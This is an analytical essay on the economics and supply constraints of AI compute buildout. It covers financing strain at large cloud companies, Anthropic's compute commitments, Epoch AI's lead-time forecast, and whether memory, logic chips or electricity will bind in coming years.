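For years the largest technology companies could pay for data centers from their own profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected in *AI data centers* that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In that quarter Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $42.4 billion, according to Moltzen. Alphabet's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion.

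After that point, the need for outside money grows much faster than spending. Suppose a company earns $100 billion in cash in a year and spends all of it on data centers. If its cash earnings grow 15% a year and its spending grows 50%, it has to raise $35 billion the next year and $93 billion the year after.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to sell over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, which implies a market of roughly $3.8 trillion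 a year. If these companies doubled their borrowing again and nobody else changed theirs, their share would rise to about 15%. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so borrowers would eventually have to offer higher interest to attract new lenders.

The Bank put the same companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. It said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, and it expected AI companies to need still more money in 2027.

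Weaker borrowers already pay more. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing. According to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, the company sold $2.3 billion of 7.875% bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and agreed to repay part of the principal early. All four high-yield data-center bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. The extra interest that investors want from the largest cloud companies had risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point during the year.

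CleanSpark's discount cost it about $35 million, which is small for a project of that size, and 董 notes that no major deal had failed. Some other borrowers pay much more. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (金融界, 2026) reports yields above 10% on some AI infrastructure debt, but also tens of billions of dollars in new financing for technology giants that same week. Capital was therefore still available in late 2026, but its price depended heavily on the borrower.

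A late input can also make capital scarcer. After a power delay at its New Mexico site, Oracle told the developer that events beyond Oracle's control might excuse it from its obligations. According to 董, people familiar with the loan said Oracle would have to pay its rent anyway, but the notice made lenders look harder at their contracts. Banks may now ask for more protection before they finance the next site, even if that site has power.

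AI companies can shrug off expensive electricity because it is a small part of their costs, but this does not work for capital, which pays for nearly everything else. Suppose the owner of a gigawatt site borrows the full $50 billion and repays it over five years:

at 8% interest: $12.5 billion a year

at 12% interest: $13.9 billion a year

The difference is equivalent to power prices rising by about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 12%, the payments also exceed the $10 billion to $13 billion a year the site could earn in rent. Real payments would be somewhat lower, since buildings and power equipment last longer than five years, but a few percentage points of interest can determine whether a project goes ahead.

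### Anthropic's commitments

By early November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due by September 30, 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| Due through 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Due from 2031 to 2045 | nearly all the rest |
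| Anthropic can end the contract, or conditions remain | $213.8 billion |

Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed amount. Some of its contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than the company itself has committed to spend on compute. As of June, they had agreed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

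At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion it owes in the first 12 months. If that $69.8 billion is part of the $447.5 billion, the remaining payments through 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by 71% to match them, which is not much for a company that grew 47% in a single quarter. But growth is slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had been 144% the quarter before. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash and available credit before it sold shares. It can therefore probably pay for several years, but a long stall in its revenue would be dangerous.

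Committing too little also costs money. Patel says that Anthropic signed for less computing power than it could have because it feared bankruptcy if revenue disappointed. Revenue then grew faster than planned, and the company had to rent computing power at short notice. Anthropic blames its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly on these rentals, though it would have made an operating profit without $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employee donations.

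Suppose a company weighing the two risks can get a gigawatt of capacity for $11 billion a year on a five-year contract, or for 50% more on one-year contracts. Over five years, that comes to $55 billion on the long contract and $82.5 billion on the short ones. If demand collapses after the first year, the company can stop after paying $16.5 billion on a short contract, but would still owe all $55 billion on the long one. The long contract is cheaper on average as long as the chance of such a collapse is below 42%. That threshold is higher if the company could resell unwanted capacity. A company that is fairly confident of demand therefore has good reason to commit years ahead.

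### Epoch AI's argument for a slowdown

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will not commit that far ahead at the scale AI's growth requires. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousand times more computing power would bring. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost $10 trillion or more. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers did not take the plan seriously. The economic model GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch calls that result dubious.

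Investors are therefore likely to scale up in steps. They might pay for ten times more computing power, then wait until companies have built it and sold services that run on it before deciding on the next tenfold increase. Larger steps require slower kinds of construction, so each wait is longer than the last.

| Main constraint | One AI developer's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
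| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The first rows are based on ordinary commercial experience. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, and Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster.

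Epoch concluded from this table that each tenfold increase in computing stock adds about a year of lead time. It estimated that OpenAI's computing stock was worth over $15 billion and growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. The stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030 on that trend, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The forecast is for one company's total computing power. Epoch thought developers could still make their largest training runs five times bigger each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their computing power.

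### Checking the arithmetic

The lead time rises from zero at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion, or 1.1 years for each of the four tenfold steps. Without the last row, it rises by two years over three steps, or eight months per step. Epoch's essay also mentions eight months per tenfold step, and says the true figure could be as low as four months. So the estimate of a full year per step depends largely on the new fab.

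The trend itself is easy to check:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) = 5.33 years

The stock grows 67-fold in that time, or 1.82 orders of magnitude, so the lead time at the end is 1.82 years longer. If we add that delay once, the stock reaches $1 trillion after about 7.2 years, in 2032 or 2033.

To get to 2035, the delay must slow growth all the way along. Once the stock has grown tenfold and the lead time is a year longer, growth that used to take one year takes two. The extra delay starts at zero and ends at 1.82 years, so on average it adds half of that to each year of trend growth:

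5.33 + ½ × 5.33 × 1.82 = 10.2 years

Epoch says only that the delays accumulate, but this method reproduces its date.

| How delays add up | Years to $1 trillion | Date, from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.3 | 2030 |
| One year per tenfold step, counted once | 7.2 | 2032 |
| One longer wait at $150 billion and another at $1 trillion | 8.2 | 2033 |
| One year per tenfold step, throughout | 10.2 | 2035 |
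| Eight months per tenfold step, throughout | 8.6 | 2034 |
| Four months per tenfold step, throughout | 6.9 | 2032 |

With the delays that give 2035, OpenAI's stock would be growing by only about 32% a year when it reached $1 trillion.

A long lead time does not slow growth by itself. A company that orders in 2026 for 2029 and in 2027 for 2030 still receives new capacity every year. Growth slows only if the company waits to see the results of one order before it places the next, so the 2035 date depends at least as much on how investors behave as on construction time.

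### Whether investors really wait

Epoch acknowledges that investors might act on earlier signals, such as benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Recent commitments suggest that many already do. Anthropic signed contracts that run to 2045 while most of its customers were free to leave, and Google was paying for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 before its 2027 data centers had earned anything. About a quarter of Anthropic's commitments still depend on conditions or include a right to withdraw, so some of this investment is being made in stages.

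Overlapping the projects also shortens the total time. Suppose an investor plans three expansions with lead times of one, two and three years. Waiting for each to finish before ordering the next takes six years. Ordering them six months apart cuts this to four, and the investor still sees the first results before the last expansion is half built. Large data centers also open building by building, so they produce some evidence before the whole site is finished.

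Companies can also shorten the delays, as xAI did at Colossus and Meta seems to be doing at Hyperion. Epoch adds that developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and that governments or robots could speed up construction. But it doubts that such measures would prevent a slowdown, and notes that it left out other possible delays, such as the time to train workers.

Another weakness of the table is that it ties each kind of construction to one developer's spending, when chipmakers build fabs for the whole market. TSMC had several under construction before any single developer needed $300 billion of chips. A developer that reaches that level can use fabs that other customers' orders have already paid for, instead of waiting four or five years from its own decision. This helps less if all the developers grow at once, because they compete for the same chips.

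Limited funding may slow growth even if lead times do not. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, an increase of only about 16% a year. Spending from 2026 to 2030 would total about $5.2 trillion, and a company with a $1 trillion stock of AI capital in 2030 would have received almost a fifth of it.

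### Growth since the forecast

Growth at the leading developers has so far been faster than the trend Epoch started from. Epoch now estimates that spending on computing power is rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Patel expected Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and OpenAI to have slightly more, which would roughly triple OpenAI's capacity again.

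Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. This large slowdown came before Epoch's forecast and followed an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

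None of this evidence properly tests the forecast yet. If Epoch was right about the delays, OpenAI's stock of compute would have doubled in the first year, compared with growing 2.2 times without them, and no public estimate is precise enough to detect that difference. Most of the capacity that opened in 2026 came from decisions made before the forecast. Projects that companies began afterward have lead times of two or three years, so they will open in 2027 and 2028.

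The leading developers' computing power can also grow faster than the world's total AI computing power for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the total in 2025. If the total grows 2.6 times in a year, as Epoch estimates it recently did, and their share rises from 25% to 35%, their own computing power grows 3.6 times. If their share kept growing 1.4 times a year, it would go from 25% to 100% in just over four years.

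The gap between growth with and without Epoch's delays should be easier to see by mid-2028. At an underlying growth rate of 2.2 times a year, OpenAI's compute stock would be about 11 times its mid-2025 size without the delays and less than six times with them. But if the underlying rate is three times a year, the stock would be about nine times its mid-2025 size even with the delays. A better sign of the delays' effect would be growth that slows year after year at several developers that still have the money to expand.

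## Which input binds at a given date

Lead times range from a few weeks for capital to most of a decade for a transmission line. The table lists the inputs roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Input | Lead time | What buyers can get sooner | Yearly growth | Evidence for the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | days to weeks for the largest companies | their own cash | 78% (four cloud companies' planned 2026 spending) | strong: dated share and bond sales |
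| CoWoS packaging | 10 months to 2 years | lines at ASE, SPIL and Amkor | about 86% in 2026 | fair: analysts' estimates |
| EUV machines | over a year in existing factories, longer in new ones | upgrades to machines already in use | over 45% in 2026 | weak: ASML publishes output, not lead times |
| Small on-site generators | 18–24 months | turbines from failed projects | doubling by the end of 2026 (Bloom) | fair: few finished plants |
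| Data-center campus | 1.5 years to a first large cluster, 2–3 years to a gigawatt | vacant buildings | over 100% (AI sites) | strong: satellite images |
| HBM from a new fab | 2–4 years | wafers from ordinary memory | 94% in 2025, in dollars | strong for SK Hynix, weaker for others |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | very little | about 10% (Siemens Energy's plan) | fair: reported waits |
| Advanced logic fab | 3–5 years | converted lines, phone makers' wafers | about 44% in 2026 (TSMC's sales) | strong: TSMC's own dates |
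| Electricians | 4–5 years to train | workers from other projects | no figure | fair: length of apprenticeships |
| Large gas plant | 4–7 years | small generators | about 11% (GE Vernova's plan) | fair: reservations inflate the backlog |
| Grid connection | 2–10 years | connections with limits at peak hours | no single figure | fair: differs by city |
| High-voltage line | 4–8 years, sometimes over 15 | better wires on existing towers | no single figure | fair: very wide range |

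The growth figures measure different things, so small gaps between them mean little. The capital figure comes from *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a data vendor's compilation of filings and earnings calls from 42 companies. The HBM figure includes price increases because Epoch AI uses Micron's estimates of the market's value, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The data center figure comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), which found that the capacity of specialized AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months. The transformer row gives the wait for an order, not the time to build a new transformer factory.

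The usual lead times are right for fabs (three to five years) and for HBM from a new fab (two to four years). *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, gives one to two years for high-end memory, which is realistic only for a maker that already has a building under way. The usual two to four years is too long for adding another CoWoS line. For financing, the usual estimate of "months" is too long for the largest borrowers and may be too short for a company that lenders distrust.

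Large power plants do not always take longer to build than fabs. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for a gas turbine, or for the transformer that connects its generator to the grid, at three to four years, up from about 18 months. A whole gas plant used to take about two years and now takes at least four, so gas plants were faster than fabs before the boom and could be again if the queue cleared. Chipmaking tools also take longer to arrive, now 12 to 24 months, up from about six, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*.

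### The lead-time argument

The argument that lead times decide which input binds has four premises:

1. Computing power needs its inputs in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits the total.
2. Demand for computing power grows faster than suppliers planned for.
3. Suppliers do not expand until they see the extra demand.
4. Some inputs then take years longer to arrive than others.

If all four are true, the shortage should move over time from inputs with short lead times to inputs with long ones, including some that are plentiful today.

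Suppose demand for computing power starts at 100 units a year and grows 50% a year, and each unit needs one unit of input A and one of input B. Suppliers of A can make 80 units a year. They need one year to respond, then double their output every year. Suppliers of B can make 200 units a year but need four years to respond.

| Year | Demand | Supply of A | Supply of B | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
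| 0 | 100 | 80 | 200 | 80 | A |
| 1 | 150 | 80 | 200 | 80 | A |
| 2 | 225 | 160 | 200 | 160 | A |
| 3 | 338 | 320 | 200 | 200 | B |
| 4 | 506 | 640 | 200 | 200 | B |

At the start there is twice as much B as anyone needs, yet B is the binding constraint three years later.

The shortage of A also hides the coming shortage of B. In year two, customers use only 160 units of B because they have no more A to go with it, so a fifth of B's capacity is idle. If B's suppliers wait until their factories are full to expand, they will not start until year three, and the extra units will come only after year seven.

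Now suppose B's buyers place their orders three years earlier, and B's suppliers also double their output every year once they have responded.

| Year | Demand | Supply of A | Supply of B | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 160 | 400 | 160 | A |
| 3 | 338 | 320 | 800 | 320 | A |
| 4 | 506 | 640 | 1,600 | 506 | neither |

B never binds, although its lead time is still four years. What matters is the lead time minus the buyers' foresight, meaning how long before the need arises somebody commits to pay for new capacity:

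effective delay = lead time − foresight

For B, this falls from four years to one, the same as for A. A forecast counts as foresight here only if it comes with a commitment. SemiAnalysis was predicting a memory shortage in 2024, but memory makers mostly waited for prices to rise.

Spare capacity buys time as well. If supply is h times current use, and use grows by a factor of g each year, the spare capacity lasts:

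ln(h) ÷ ln(g) years

B's spare capacity would last ln(2) ÷ ln(1.5) = 1.7 years if A did not limit B's use. An input runs short when its spare capacity lasts less time than its effective delay. B would therefore run short with a four-year delay, but not with the one-year delay that early orders allow.

Which input binds also depends on how fast suppliers expand. If A's suppliers raised output by 50% a year instead of doubling it, A would still be the limit in year three, at 180 units, and B would become the limit a year later.

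### AI's share of chip components in 2025

Predicting the next constraint from what is scarce now is simpler, but it can be misleading. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, so Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. That conclusion was reasonable for 2025, but it was a poor guide to logic supply in the years that followed.

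If AI's use of logic wafers doubles every year and the supply stays fixed, its share goes from 12% to 24%, 48% and 96%. The spare supply lasts:

ln(1 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(2) = 3.1 years

Fabs take so long to build that TSMC would have had to start in 2025 or earlier to prevent a shortage, even though AI was using only about an eighth of the supply.

In practice, 3 nm wafers ran short much sooner. TSMC told Google in late 2025 that it was sold out. One reason is that Epoch AI's total covers all wafers from 3 nm to 5 nm. Most of Nvidia's accelerators in 2025 used versions of the 5 nm process. AI chip designers then moved to 3 nm at around the same time with Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3. If a third of the wafers in Epoch AI's total were 3 nm and all AI chips moved to them, AI's share of 3 nm wafers would start at 36%, and the spare supply would last a year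 and a half.

AI firms also cannot get every wafer. If other customers kept half of the 3 nm supply, the rest would last only about six months:

ln(0.5 ÷ 0.36) ÷ ln(2) = 0.5 years

According to Chen, Apple and Nvidia still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September 2026, when 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all in short supply.

AI's use of wafers has probably more than doubled in a year, too. Patel's figure is 61,000 advanced logic wafers per gigawatt of Rubin accelerators. At that rate, the 20 gigawatts of data centers he expects the US to add in 2026 would take 1.2 million wafers, over a third of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI counted for 2025. The comparison is rough because some of those data centers will hold older accelerators or ordinary servers, but it also leaves out data centers in other countries. Nvidia is also moving most of its processors and networking chips to 3 nm,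 and Epoch AI's estimate counts only accelerators.

TSMC has raised its 3 nm output considerably, so the supply lasted longer than these figures imply. Even so, lead times were a better warning of the logic shortage than AI's share of the supply was.

### Chips or electricity

Dylan Patel believes that chips have the longest lead times and will be the main limit on computing power through 2030. He regards CoWoS, data centers and electricity as earlier bottlenecks with shorter lead times and much simpler supply chains. When Dwarkesh Patel told him in the interview that parts for one turbine were unavailable until after 2030, Dylan Patel replied that there are many other ways to generate power and that they don't need to be efficient. Car factories, for example, could make engines for generators as demand for vehicle engines falls. He expects about half of the capacity that developers add at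 the end of the decade to use on-site power.

In May 2026, Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations management at the Wharton School, argued the opposite view, that transformers, gas turbines and transmission lines are the binding constraint on AI. He cites sold-out turbine makers, slow permits for new lines, and waits of about two and a half years for large transformers. He writes that data centers in PJM's territory will add five to seven gigawatts of demand a year, while only two to three gigawatts of new generation will come online.

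Gallino's figures show that adding electricity supply is slow, but not that it is slower than adding chip supply. Two and a half years is less time than it takes to build a fab, and he does not compare the two. He also says little about on-site power, the main reason Patel gives for his view.

The IEA makes a better case because it deals with on-site power directly. It calculates that a developer needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its data center uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Turbines are also scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site power is a faster route for data centers at scale. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of planned US projects with on-site gas had started clearing land or building. *The IEA Weighs in* puts the proposed on-site capacity at 70 gigawatts, with 5.6 gigawatts under construction.

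Both sides largely agree about the grid. *US Grid Constraints*, which Dylan Patel co-wrote, is as pessimistic as Gallino. It forecasts that the US will add barely 15 gigawatts of dependable supply a year, rising to 20 or more by the end of the decade. This counts only what a grid operator can rely on when supplies are tight, so solar panels and batteries add much less than their full capacity. The analysis also forecasts that by 2027 US grids as a whole will have no spare capacity beyond the reserves they need, and says that utilities often promise power for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029.

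The forecasts for on-site power are much further apart.

| Forecaster | On-site power | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 15–27 GW of gas, mostly in the US | total by 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | 37 GW of gas, fuel cells and nuclear in the US | total by 2028 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | over 50 GW of equipment in the US | each year by 2029 |

Xinhua reported that Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to be 70 gigawatts short of power in 2028, with on-site sources closing just over half of that gap and leaving 33 gigawatts. But the shortage would reduce computing capacity only if there were enough chips to fill the data centers that lacked power.

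A rough calculation shows how much depends on on-site power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect yearly additions of US data centers to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, or about 59 in 2029 at a constant growth rate. Their forecast is based partly on a forecast of AI chips, so it is a reasonable guide to how much power the available chips will need. In the table, data centers get all 20 gigawatts of new grid supply, which is a generous assumption, plus different amounts of on-site power.

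| Assumption about on-site power | Data centers with power in 2029 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 GW | electricity |
| IEA's high figure, spread over five years | 25 GW | electricity |
| 50 GW of equipment, 70% more than needed | 49 GW | electricity |
| 50 GW of equipment, 30% more than needed | 58 GW | about even |
| 50 GW of equipment, none of it spare | 70 GW | chips |

The construction times for fabs, large power plants and grid upgrades are the same in every row. The binding input changes only with how much of a substitute developers can get and how much of it they need as backup. The 50 gigawatts is a forecast of developers' demand, which manufacturers may not be able to meet.

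Developers need less backup if they accept more downtime. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's new AI sites aim for 99%, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. On-site power costs much less at that standard because most of its extra cost comes from spare equipment. If other AI developers follow Meta, the IEA's overbuilding estimate will be too high for them.

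Developers have strong reasons to accept poor substitutes. According to Xinhua, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that delaying a one-gigawatt data center by three months costs about $10 billion in revenue, while expensive generators add about $2 billion to the purchase price. Some companies are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, and xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy says a data center with converted engines can be running in two years.

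Chips have no equally good substitute, since even those made on older nodes need memory and packaging. This difference in substitutes supports Patel's view more than construction times do, because a large gas plant now takes at least as long to build as a fab.

Prices in 2026 also suggest that memory was scarcer than electricity. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*, contract prices for DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter and 58% to 63% in the second, so they roughly tripled in six months. GE Vernova priced its turbine orders in the first half of the year only 20% higher than those at the end of 2025. If power were the tighter limit worldwide, chips would pile up in storage, and buyers would have less reason to bid up memory. This evidence is imperfect because buyers may be stocking up for data centers that open later, and some suppliers choose not to raise prices when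 they run short.

The same compilation concludes that electricity will replace memory as the main constraint in 2027. It cites a median of 61 months from grid connection request to operation, and a PJM auction that fell 6,623 megawatts short of its target. Neither figure accounts for on-site power. The compilation also quotes the chief executive of SK Hynix, who expects the memory industry's worst supply shortage ever in 2027. Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027, and the IEA expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

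Memory is therefore most likely to limit the world's AI computing power through 2027. From 2028, new memory fabs and 3 nm fabs will add supply, and US developers will need far more on-site power than they have installed so far. Electricity could then become the limit in the United States, even if Patel is right about construction times. If on-site power grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, chips will probably remain the limit, and EUV machines could replace memory as the main shortage.

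### Testing the argument on 2023 to 2026

Demand for AI chips took off in early 2023. The second column shows when new supply of each input would have arrived, given its lead time, if suppliers had responded immediately.

| Input | Expected new supply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | from 2024 | supply grew on time, but was still short in late 2026 |
| Data centers and small generators | from late 2024 | power delays in 2025, then a surge in on-site projects |
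| HBM | 2025 to 2027 | makers delayed new fabs, and a severe shortage followed in 2026 |
| Advanced logic | 2026 to 2028 | 3 nm short since late 2025, with new fabs due from 2027 |
| Large gas plants | 2027 to 2030 | GE Vernova's turbines mostly sold out through 2030 |

If the argument is right, the shortage should move down the table, and to some extent it did. Patel says the main bottleneck was first CoWoS, then power and data centers, and then chips. This order fits the lead times only if electricity's lead time is taken to be about two years, the time needed to install small generators. If it were instead the lead time of a large gas plant, the power shortage should have come last and lasted longest. So a forecaster needs the lead time of the fastest substitute that buyers will accept, which may be much shorter than that of the usual product.

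The shortage of CoWoS packaging lasted longer than the argument implied. It should have ended by about 2025, but demand grew as fast as TSMC's capacity. A short lead time helps end a shortage only if suppliers can expand capacity faster than demand grows, and forecasters kept underestimating demand.

Judging by construction times alone, one would also not have expected memory to be scarcer than logic. A memory fab takes no longer to build than a logic fab, and often less time, yet the memory shortage became more severe. Memory makers had less foresight than TSMC and had paused building new fabs while TSMC kept going, so their effective delay was longer.

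In 2024, Epoch AI correctly named packaging and HBM as the constraints at the time, and forecast that power would be the first constraint on the largest training runs by 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. It is too early to judge that forecast, but power has so far grown faster than Epoch's central estimate. Epoch expected US data-center capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, or roughly 8 gigawatts a year, and called this arguably conservative. SemiAnalysis now expects growth of 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. Xinhua cites a count of 49.2 gigawatts in operation and another 69.6 under construction, which together exceed Epoch's figure for 2030.

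Epoch said that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. Many companies have since done this, and others have found faster ways to get power. Forecasting a bottleneck can therefore help prevent it, if buyers believe the forecast early enough to act.

Lead times can also change after a forecast is made. Quartz (2026) reports that the US energy regulator has accepted faster procedures for more than 50 gigawatts of new generation, though nobody yet knows how much time they will save. Even approved projects may not be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers in PJM's territory have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects since 2020 after signing full connection agreements. The main causes were permitting problems, late equipment and failed financing.

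Many inputs share suppliers, which the argument does not account for. Memory makers and logic makers both need EUV machines, so if one group expands faster, it can slow the other. Utilities and on-site power plants both need transformers, and the supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. If everyone expands at once, lead times may therefore be longer than suppliers separately quote.

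The binding constraint may differ from place to place. Chips can be shipped anywhere, but a data center needs power at its site, so power can be the constraint in some places but not others. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Companies also run short of different things. Patel says Google had data centers to fill but could not get enough of its own TPUs, so it bought Nvidia's chips too. The server maker Supermicro reported lower revenue than expected because some customers were waiting for power, cooling or networking.

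Suppose one company has 10 gigawatts of power but chips for only 6, and another has 6 gigawatts of power and chips for 10. Together they have 16 gigawatts of power and enough chips to use it, but they can run only 12. The first company will correctly say that chips are the bottleneck, and the second will correctly say that power is. If the second company rents space from the first for its spare chips, all 16 gigawatts can run without anyone building a fab or a power plant.
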